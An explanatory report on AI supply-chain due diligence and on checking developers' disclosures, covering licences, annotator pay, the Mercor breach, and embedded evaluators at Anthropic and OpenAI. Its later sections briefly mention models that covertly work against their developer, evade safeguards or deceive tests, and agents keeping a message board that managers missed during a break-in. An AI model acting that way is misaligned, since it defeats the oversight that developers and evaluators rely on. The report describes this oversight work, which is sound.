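| Supplier | Question | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Data seller | Who owns each document, and does the licence allow AI training? | The licences, and a file linking each document to one |
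| Annotation firm | Who does the work, where and for what pay? Do they use AI tools? | Pay records, task instructions, a list of approved tools |
| Base-model maker | How much computing did the model take, and did it start from another model? | Model Documentation Form, licence, written estimate of computing |
| Software supplier | Which outside components does the product contain? | Component list |
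| Testing firm | Have you sold these test questions, or similar ones, as training data? | Signed statement, dated copies of the test |

A developer that tunes a supplier's model for the EU market needs to know how much computing was used to train it in order to apply the AI Act's one-third limit. Asking suppliers about their use of AI tools matters because an annotator who pastes tasks into a chatbot produces synthetic data, which the developer could then describe wrongly in its public summary. OpenAI's Supplier Code of Conduct, updated on 15 October 2026, requires suppliers to get approval for AI tools that handle its data or help produce work for it.

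A supplier asked to send the licences for 20 specific documents by Friday will find it harder to answer falsely than one asked whether it respects copyright, since it can say yes to that without checking. If the supplier needs three weeks to find the licences, that suggests its records are poorly organised.

### What to put in the contract

| Term | What the supplier agrees to | What the developer gains |
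|---|---|---|
| Warranty of provenance | The material came from the stated sources, and the supplier had the right to sell it | A claim for breach of contract if this is untrue |
| Record-keeping | Keep licences, consents and processing logs for a set period | Evidence for its own disclosures, and for court |
| Audit right | Let the developer or its auditor inspect records and premises | A way to test the supplier's answers |
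| Flow-down clause | Impose the same terms on subcontractors | Some control over firms it has no contract with |
| Notice of breach | Report security incidents and newly discovered gaps by a deadline | Time to cut off access or stop using the material |
| Compensation | Pay for losses the supplier causes, often up to a limit | Money, if the supplier has it |
| Termination | Let the developer suspend or end the contract after a serious failure | A credible threat, and a way out |

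A few words can empty a warranty of most of its value. If a seller promises that "to the best of its knowledge" it has all the necessary licences, a seller that never looked may have kept its promise. A developer could ask for this instead:

> The seller has a written licence for each document, permitting its use in AI training, and will deliver the documents with a file that links each one to its licence.

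OpenAI's code tells suppliers to keep "records sufficient to establish provenance" but does not specify for how long. Signatories of the EU Code must keep their own documentation for ten years, so they should ask suppliers to keep records at least as long. Taking a copy at delivery would be safer still, in case the supplier has closed by the time anyone asks for the records.

OpenAI can inspect a supplier's books, records and facilities during the contract and for one year afterwards, but American authors generally have three years to bring a copyright claim, so a claim may come after the right to inspect has expired. OpenAI can also audit only compliance with the security measures. For provenance, it relies on a vaguer duty in its code, which requires suppliers to provide information or access "upon reasonable request".

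OpenAI requires its suppliers' subcontractors to sign security terms at least as strict as its own. Google's supplier code also extends to subcontractors and firms further down the chain. Data companies pass on similar duties. *Scale's Business Partners Code of Conduct* binds Scale AI's vendors and their subcontractors, and Defined.ai's *Supplier Code of Conduct* requires the company's suppliers to collect data "only with informed consent". But a subcontractor normally owes these duties to the firm that hired it, so if that firm closes or refuses to act, the developer may be unable to enforce them unless the contracts give it direct rights.

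OpenAI's code requires suppliers to report an actual or suspected security incident within 48 hours. They must also report gaps in provenance, but the code sets no deadline for that. A seller that discovers a forged licence in March could arguably report it in June, after OpenAI has trained a model on the material.

Termination clauses usually require the supplier to return or delete the developer's data. A developer that buys data cannot return text it has already trained on, so the contract should also specify whether the developer may keep using the data, and models trained on it, after the contract ends.

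### Microsoft's requirements for AI suppliers

Microsoft's programme shows how a buyer can make all of this routine. New suppliers within its scope cannot start work until they have completed the compliance tasks. Existing suppliers must confirm each year, within 90 days of being asked, that they meet the Data Protection Requirements. If a supplier misses the deadline, its status changes from "Green" to "Red" and Microsoft's systems stop processing new orders for the affected work.

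Microsoft (2026) separately requires suppliers of AI systems to report error rates and performance for each intended use, document predictable failures, and notify Microsoft when they learn something new about accuracy. For example, a firm that sells Microsoft a transcription model should define how much background noise the model can handle before its errors become unacceptable. These requirements give Microsoft more information than the EU's Model Documentation Form gives a downstream developer.

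The requirement on training data is weaker. In the Microsoft (2024) version, disclosures "should encourage transparency" in model architecture, training data and decisions. But the evidence listed beside that requirement was a log of system failures and the supplier's responses, which would not show where the data came from. The 2026 version has the same mismatch.

Microsoft has also dropped some AI requirements. According to Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026), the March 2026 version no longer requires suppliers to red-team their own systems (attack them to find weaknesses) or to identify demographic groups for whom the system may work worse. Schellman, an audit firm that sells these assessments, describes most of the changes as consolidation. It also reports a new ban on AI practices that Microsoft classes as prohibited.

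An independent assessment may not reveal a supplier's past failures, because the assessor's letter must contain no exceptions and the supplier has to fix every problem before submitting it. Microsoft gets a supplier that is compliant, at least on paper, but may never learn, for example, that the supplier kept no record of its subcontractors until the week before it submitted the letter.

### Component lists

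A component list is a machine-readable inventory of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. Its main use so far has been in security. If someone finds malicious code in a software library, a company with good lists can search them for the affected version instead of asking every supplier.

There are two common formats. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation and began as a way to record software licences. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software-security nonprofit. Both can now describe AI models and datasets. This is a shortened CycloneDX list for an imaginary legal model:

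```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "Contract-Drafter",
      "version": "2.1",
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "datasets": [{ "ref": "articles-3" }]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "articles-3",
      "name": "Legal articles, batch 3",
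      "supplier": { "name": "Example Data Ltd" },
      "licenses": [{ "license": { "name": "Contract 2026-114" } }]
    },
    {
      "type": "library",
      "name": "example-router",
      "version": "4.2.0"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first component is the model, and the "ref" line connects it to the dataset below. If Example Data later admits that batch 3 contains unlicensed articles, the developer can find every model trained on it within minutes. The last component is an ordinary software library.

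Governments have begun to agree on what such lists should contain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) traces the idea to 2023, when the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote that software component lists should cover AI models and the data they depend on. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum contents in seven categories: the list itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security, and performance measures.

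For each model, the G7 list includes a name, version, producer, licence, hash and lineage, meaning any earlier model that the producer tuned or copied from. A hash is a string of characters calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A customer with such a list for Composer 2 would have known about Kimi K2.5 without intercepting any traffic. For datasets, Digital Watch's *G7 working group advances cybersecurity approach for AI systems* reports that the list includes provenance, content, sensitivity, licences, and the tools used to create or change the data.

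The G7's list of contents is voluntary and adds to the list for ordinary software, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated in July. The law firm Morgan Lewis thinks following the G7 list could help companies comply with some duties under the AI Act (*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026).

A list can have every field filled in and still be wrong. The G7 group recommends a digital signature, which shows who signed the list and that nobody has changed it since, but not that "Contract 2026-114" exists or covers all the articles. The group also asks whoever writes the list to enter "unknown" where a component's maker gives no version. A buyer should follow up on an honest "unknown" rather than penalise it, because penalties would teach suppliers to guess.

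### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. It covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews, including how the organisation records where its data comes from and deals with its suppliers. Auditors from a certification body read documents, interview staff and check samples of records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

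A management system certificate is reasonable evidence that the organisation had a working process when the auditors visited. A data seller with a certificate should be able to explain who checks licences and what happens when one is missing. Because the auditors certify the management system and not the product, the certificate does not show that a particular dataset is licensed, or that a particular model is accurate or safe.

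Buyers should also check which part of the company the certificate covers. Microsoft has evidently had trouble with this for ISO 27001, a similar standard on information security. It tells software suppliers to submit a certificate that covers the software it is buying, not one for a data centre.

Microsoft accepts an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead of an independent assessment against its AI requirements. This saves suppliers from paying for two audits. The supplier must still declare that it meets every requirement, but Microsoft relies on the supplier's word for some facts about the product, possibly including its error rates when there is background noise.

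Certification can fail badly, as a factory fire in Karachi shows. In August 2012 Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory, was certified under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. About three weeks later a fire killed more than 250 people there, many trapped by barred windows and locked exits. The Italian certification firm RINA had relied on a local subcontractor to inspect the factory. The factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, agreed in 2016 to pay another $5.15 million in compensation. Inspectors checking an AI supplier would find a missing data licence much harder to notice than a locked exit.

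### Licence labels that turned out to be wrong

Developers cannot safely rely on the licence a hosting site shows for a dataset. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers and lawyers, published an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets used to tune language models (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, *The Data Provenance Initiative*). The group traced each dataset to its creators and compared their licence with the one shown on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets, and more than half of the licences they showed were wrong. The sites often showed a more permissive licence than the creator had chosen.

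These rates describe hosting sites in 2023 and do not predict how many documents from a commercial seller will lack licences. In 2024, the same group audited nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than 33% had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried restrictions on commercial use. Restricted material had been compiled into datasets with less restrictive licences. A developer that checks only the dataset's licence would miss this, so it has to check individual documents.

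Another 2024 study by the group, *Consent in Crisis*, examined 14,000 web domains and found that many had begun to block AI crawlers within the previous year. A developer that buys web data should therefore ask when the seller collected it and what each site allowed on that date.

### Checking a million documents

Suppose a developer pays $2 million for a million legal articles. The seller licensed 900,000 from publishers and bought the other 100,000 from a subcontractor. The seller does not know that 40,000 of the subcontractor's articles, 4% of the purchase, have no licence.

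The developer cannot check every article, so it checks a random sample. The chance that a sample of n articles contains no unlicensed ones is 0.96^n. This is 13% for a sample of 50 and about 1 in 200,000 for a sample of 300. In a sample of 300, the developer should expect to find 12 unlicensed articles.

These figures hold only if the checker recognises every missing licence. If she notices only half, the chance of finding none rises to 36% for 50 articles but only to 0.2% for 300. For each article, she should confirm that the licence covers it and permits AI training, and that whoever signed it owned the rights. At 20 minutes an article, checking 300 would take 100 hours.

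The developer can detect unlicensed articles more easily if it knows which articles came from the subcontractor. Two-fifths of that batch is unlicensed, so a random sample of only ten articles from it has a 0.6% chance of containing no unlicensed ones. This is a practical reason to insist on a file that records each document's source. Without that file, the developer has to search all million articles for a problem confined to a tenth of them.

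The developer should choose the sample, because a seller would naturally pick its best-documented articles. Even if 300 randomly chosen articles all had licences, the usual 95% upper limit on the unlicensed share would be about 1%, or up to 10,000 articles in a collection of one million.

### Who bears the loss

If the developer finds the unlicensed articles before training, it can remove all 40,000 and ask for a refund of 4% of the price, or $80,000. The seller can then claim that money from the subcontractor.

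Now suppose the developer finds the articles only after releasing the model, when the copyright owners sue. A court decides that the copying was unlawful and that 10,000 of the articles qualify for fixed damages under US law. At the ordinary minimum of $750 for each work, the developer owes $7.5 million. The seller's promise doesn't excuse the developer, because the copyright owners never agreed to it. The developer has to pay them and then try to recover the money from the seller.

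The subcontractor is a small firm with only $300,000. The table shows who bears the loss, in millions of dollars, excluding legal fees and the cost of retraining the model.

| The developer's contract with the seller | Developer | Seller | Subcontractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensation, and the seller can pay | 0 | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| Compensation limited to the $2 million price | 5.5 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
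| Full compensation, but the seller has closed with no assets | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |

Many contracts limit compensation to roughly what the buyer paid, which would leave this developer with most of the loss. It could ask for a higher limit for copyright claims and for proof that the seller's insurance covers them, because a promise of unlimited compensation is worth very little from a firm with two employees and no insurance. In the last row, the developer probably has no contract claim against the subcontractor either, unless the flow-down clause gave it one.

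Under OpenAI's published terms, a supplier whose breach of the security measures causes a security incident must reimburse certain costs, such as notifying victims and monitoring their credit. But that duty is subject to the limits on liability in the main contract, which OpenAI does not publish.

### Annotation workers

In 2022, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, published guidelines for buying annotation work. It asks developers to pay workers above the local living wage, run a pilot before the main project, choose suitable workers, give them tested instructions, and set up regular communication with them. A pilot shows how long a task takes, which determines workers' hourly earnings when a firm pays per task. A developer who pays 50 cents for a task and assumes it takes three minutes would expect a worker to earn $10 an hour,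 but she earns $3 if it takes ten minutes.

OpenAI's code follows some of this advice. Suppliers must warn recruits about distressing material, provide breaks and mental-health support where needed, and let workers pause or decline harmful tasks without losing pay they are legally owed. They must not require unpaid work. However, the code only requires suppliers to follow wage laws, including the minimum wage, which in many countries is below a living wage. It allows a working week of up to 60 hours, and more in emergencies.

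A developer can pay a supplier well while the supplier's workers earn little. In January 2023, *Time* reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama, an outsourcing firm, $12.50 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text. Workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama said its rate also covered buildings, benefits and managers. The contracts were signed in 2021, before the Partnership on AI published its final guidelines, so they are not evidence that OpenAI ignored those guidelines. The case shows why a developer should ask for the workers' pay records as well as the supplier's hourly rate.

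Evidence on whether companies now follow the guidelines is thin and comes mostly from the companies themselves. In 2022 the Partnership on AI published a case study, written with DeepMind, of how the company had adopted them. It covers DeepMind's procedures more than workers' earnings. Anthropic states in a system card that it works only with platforms that follow its standards for workers' wellbeing. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, notes that the card does not disclose what those standards are. An annotator therefore cannot tell whether her employer is breaking them.

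Workers are the best check on these claims because, as Shen and colleagues point out, no one can tell from the model itself what the workers earned. OpenAI's code lets subcontracted and platform workers report concerns to the company directly and anonymously. It also lets OpenAI request records of each worker's contract, age, employment dates, and fees paid by or to the worker. OpenAI could show that these powers matter by publishing how many complaints it received and how many suppliers it made repay their workers.

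### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits experts such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data. In spring 2026 attackers breached the company through LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects software to AI models. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) traces the breach to a poisoned update. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) reported on 2 April that Mercor had confirmed the breach and that its customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

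The breach threatened both the developers and the workers. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the attackers may have obtained details of how leading developers train their models. One supplier held information from several competitors that try hard to keep such details from one another. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), lists biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers among the exposed material.

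Meta suspended its work with Mercor within days, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. By late April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, one of them on behalf of more than 40,000 people. The plaintiffs also allege that Mercor was breaking privacy and labour laws before the theft through the way it monitored its workers and shared their data.

Ordinary supplier controls would have helped only partly. With a component list, Mercor could have quickly learned that it was using the poisoned version of LiteLLM, but only after someone had discovered the poisoning. A questionnaire would probably not have revealed the poisoning, since Mercor could truthfully have answered that it installed updates promptly. A contract term requiring the supplier to keep only the data it needs, and to delete the rest as each project ends, would have limited the damage most. OpenAI's published security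 terms require deletion when the contract ends, which may be years after a project finishes.

Compensation has limits here too. A supplier can pay for letters to 40,000 people, but compensation can't make a training method secret again once a competitor has learned it. Meta's suspension of work was quick and needed no court, but it also stopped paid work for people who had done nothing wrong and whose data had just been exposed. A contract could require the developer to pay for finished tasks during a suspension.

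### Where these controls stop working

OpenAI and Microsoft can dictate terms because suppliers want their business. A start-up that rents a model from OpenAI lacks that power. OpenAI demands the right to inspect its suppliers' records, but would be unlikely to give the start-up the same right to inspect its own. The start-up can use the AI Act's 14-day procedure if it sells in the EU, rely on published documents, and test the model itself. When it buys data, it may do better with a smaller collection whose licences it can read than with a larger one that comes with a general promise.

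Flow-down clauses also reach a smaller share of firms at each step down the supply chain. If every firm passes the terms on to 90% of its own suppliers, they reach only about 66% of the firms four steps down, and the developer doesn't know which ones. The developer can limit the number of steps by forbidding further subcontracting without its consent. That works for annotation and purchased data, but not for open-source software, because its volunteer authors haven't signed a contract.

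The most common weakness of supplier questionnaires is that a company can collect more answers than it can check. A developer that sends 100 questions to 200 suppliers gets 20,000 answers. Checking each for half an hour would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work. The developer could instead check ten important answers from each of its 20 riskiest suppliers, which would take 100 hours, and tell all 200 suppliers that it might check their answers next time.

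A developer's own disclosures should also show which facts it checked. A developer that writes "All purchased data is licensed" turns the seller's promise into its own claim. A more accurate entry would read: "The seller states that it has licences for all one million articles. We checked 300 chosen at random and found a valid licence for each." That statement will still be true if someone later finds an unlicensed article.

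## Checking that a disclosure is true

A developer may state that it checked 300 purchased articles and found a valid licence for each, but readers have to trust that it did. Whether an outsider can test a disclosure depends on whether the evidence is in the model's behaviour, in the developer's files, or only in employees' memories.

### Which claims an outsider can check

| Claim | Best check | What could still go wrong |
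|---|---|---|
| "The model scores 82% on this test" | Use the model: repeat the test | The developer has changed the model or left out details of its method |
| "We removed sites that opted out" | See records: the filtering code and its logs | Staff ran the filter on only some of the data |
| "Annotators earned at least $15 an hour" | See records: payments to individual workers | The supplier's records are false |
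| "Safety staff could object before release" | Interview the staff, and compare their answers with dated messages | Employees fear for their jobs |
| "We used no other data" | No complete check | Nobody recorded the missing dataset |
| "We would have delayed the release if the risk had been higher" | No check until such a case arises | The developer changes its mind |

Anyone with access to a model can try to reproduce the developer's tests, although Wan and colleagues found that companies often published too little detail for outsiders to do so. Regulators can demand some records, but other outsiders usually need the developer's permission or a court order to see them.

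Even claims that are easy to test can be wrong if nobody tests them. A laboratory can measure the vitamins in food, but when the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random in 1994, 48% had labels that misstated the amount of vitamins A and C, as Shen and colleagues recount. The agency later stopped random sampling.

### What tests on a model reveal about its data

The simplest test is extraction, in which the tester gives the model the opening of a passage and sees whether it continues with the exact words. A long, exact continuation of an obscure text is good evidence that the developer trained on the text or a copy of it. A failure proves little, because a model may have learned from a text that testers can't get it to reproduce. An exact match can also mislead. Shen and colleagues cite research in which models completed passages word for word even though the passages were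 not in their training data, apparently by combining fragments of other texts.

A membership test is a statistical test that compares how well a model predicts a document with how well it predicts similar documents that the developer did not use in training. Models usually predict text from their training data better.

Suppose a test flags 90% of the documents a developer used and wrongly flags 5% of those it did not use. An authors' association runs it on 1,000 documents, of which the developer used 100. The test flags 90 of the used documents and 45 of the 900 unused ones, so 90 of the 135 flags, or two in three, are right. If the developer had used only 10 of the 1,000, the test would flag 9 of those and about 50 others, so fewer than one flag in six would be right.

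One flag is therefore weak evidence that a developer used a particular book, but many flags on one owner's work are much stronger evidence that the developer used some of it. A newspaper that tests 500 articles should expect about 25 flags if the developer used none of them. If it gets 80, it can estimate that the developer used about 65, though it can't tell which. This estimate assumes that the wrong flags are independent. If other websites quoted the newspaper heavily, the model might predict all its articles well without having been trained on the originals.

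Real membership tests are usually much weaker than this imaginary one. In 2024, researchers at the University of Washington and other institutions tried several on language models with public training data, and most of the tests did little better than guessing.

These tests are better at catching false entries than omissions, though developers have more reason to omit a source than to invent one. A tester who has an entry knows what to look for. For example, a tester can check a developer's claim to have trained on a Polish legal archive by running a membership test on documents from that archive. To catch a pirated library that the developer left off its list, the tester first has to suspect that library.

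Website owners can plant a "canary", a unique made-up sentence, on their pages to help detect omissions from a developer's disclosure. If a model later completes the sentence, its developer probably trained it on those pages or a copy of them. The owner must plant the canary before the crawler arrives, and the model may never learn a sentence that appeared only once.

### Proofs of training

Cryptography could in principle let a developer prove which data it trained a model on without showing anyone the data. The developer would first publish a hash of the dataset, which would no longer match the dataset if anyone altered a file. It would then have to prove that training on that dataset produced the finished model.

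In one method, called proof of learning, the developer saves copies of the model throughout training. An assessor repeats a few short stretches of training and compares the results with the saved copies. The assessor has to see some of the training data, and researchers have since found ways to forge the saved copies.

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that the developer carried out the training as described, and it can be checked without seeing the data. These proofs are slow to produce. In 2024, researchers needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and the largest language models have many thousands of times more parameters.

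Even a perfect proof that was easy to produce would show only which files a developer trained on. Claims about consent and pay would still need other evidence.

### Checking records and asking staff

METR, the evaluation nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In its 2025 review, METR used private evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. For a later review, it received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

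This kind of access can reveal errors that testing the model would not. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, relying partly on a survey of how staff used them. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse for the survey to show much. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests, and judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish the conclusion.

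Records can also show that a carefully worded claim gives the wrong impression. In August 2026, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, which METR read. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall factor above two seemed plausible. Using one indicator in the private report, METR calculated a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may have been literally true, but only someone with the private figures could see how close the estimate was to two.

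### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a six-member METR team "employee-like access". According to Dmytro Syzov (2026), reporting for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, the team has company laptops, office space, and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team members as they would to colleagues.

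Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Anthropic's position is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

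Three weeks later, METR published a major assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but under broader terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR had worked on it since 12 August, two months before the announcement, so the assessment is a poor guide to how the narrower terms will work.

For this assessment, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

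METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgment of it. In METR's earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions that METR noted (*METR's Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*).

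The House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. On 4 December, the company's head of UK and Ireland refused, but acknowledged that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White (2026)). The committee's chair replied the same day and asked to see the assessment in confidence by 11 December (Byrne (2026)).

### OpenAI's four assessors

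On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators employee-like access. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower and give each assessor a defined subject.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
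| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Copies of the model saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working at OpenAI with Goodfire's own analysis software |

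Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce says it takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing, equipment and office space. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

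Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. The public will therefore learn least about these models, for which it also has the fewest other sources of information. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

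Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential.

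OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Transluce's staff were not due to start until early December, and Apollo's pilot runs for four months, so it is too early to judge the programme by its reports.

### Why developers limit access, and what critics reply

Anthropic says it does not publish everything that bears on safety because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's assessment by arguing that the details could show other laboratories how to move faster. This is a stronger argument than ordinary commercial secrecy, since Anthropic is urging the industry to slow down. It justifies keeping the details from competitors, but Byrne points out that a company can show a document to a parliamentary committee without publishing it. Anthropic's only remaining objection would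 be that the committee might leak it.

OpenAI's main defence is that embedded assessment is new and has no agreed standards. It expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. The head of this work at OpenAI says assessors already get access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but that does not help an employee who wants to raise a concern without the company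 knowing.

The Hugging Face break-in shows why conversations and messages matter to an assessor. An OpenAI team had noticed the agents' message board in May, but the managers who handled the July alert did not know about it. An assessor who read both teams' messages might have connected the board to the alert, which would have been impossible by testing only a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar argument, on the grounds that the incident arose long before any release.

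Evaluators need more than access to check a disclosure. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that their expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If only one team can run a test, nobody else can find out whether that team made a mistake.

Developers that give evaluators access voluntarily can also withhold it. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British government's AI Security Institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). The refusal did not end the relationship, since the institute later tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, but it shows that Anthropic could choose which models to submit.

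### Annual audits and grades of assurance

From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in a US state law. A developer could release several models between audits, so an annual audit is better suited to checking whether the company follows its procedures than to catching a problem before a particular release.

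Readers can't tell from the word "audit" how thoroughly the auditor checked. Financial auditors distinguish two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, they mainly ask questions and compare figures, then report that they found nothing to suggest a serious error. For reasonable assurance, they test records and controls, then give an opinion that the accounts are fair.

The same distinction would help readers of a training-data summary. An assessor giving limited assurance might interview the data team and look for contradictions in the summary. For reasonable assurance, she might trace 300 randomly chosen files to their sources and compare the published list of datasets with the company's storage logs. That comparison could reveal an omitted dataset that tests on the finished model would probably not detect.

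In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed a scale designed for AI. Its four "AI Assurance Levels" run from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Higher levels require more access, so a developer that allows only a short visit could not present the result as equivalent to months of inspection.

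### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and required the partners in charge to rotate every five years. It also created a public body to inspect audit firms, but companies still pay their own auditors.

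Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI would be hard to reconcile with such rules. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may still be useful, but it deserves less weight as an independent check.

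Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also objects to Anthropic's comparison of METR to bank examiners, because examiners have legal authority over a bank, while METR works at Anthropic's discretion.

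METR showed that it is willing to contradict Anthropic in public when it criticized the February risk report. But METR agreed with that report's conclusion, so the criticism did Anthropic little harm. A finding that delayed a profitable model would test their relationship more.

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had chosen and paid the firms that measured their emissions, and auditors routinely reported figures just below the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because these changes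 were made together, it is unclear which mattered most. Illinois could try the same combination by assigning auditors from an approved list and having a second firm repeat part of the work.

### Whistleblowers

An assessor cannot check some claims without knowing what to ask. If managers decided in an unrecorded meeting to ignore a warning, and the company then reports that nobody raised concerns, only the people at the meeting can contradict it.

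Those people need protection because developers control their jobs and often much of their wealth. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists revealed it.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to whoever made the report, and inform directors at least every three months. In the EU, the AI Office opened a channel for confidential reports in November 2025, and the EU's general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act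 since August 2026.

These channels avoid one weakness of embedded assessment. An OpenAI employee can tell California's attorney general something that Apollo could not publish without OpenAI's confirmation. The attorney general still has to investigate, because an employee may misunderstand events or know only part of them.

SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, but its value to workers outside the state is doubtful. An annotator in Kenya may be the only person willing to contradict a developer's claim about pay, and California law may not protect her if she does.

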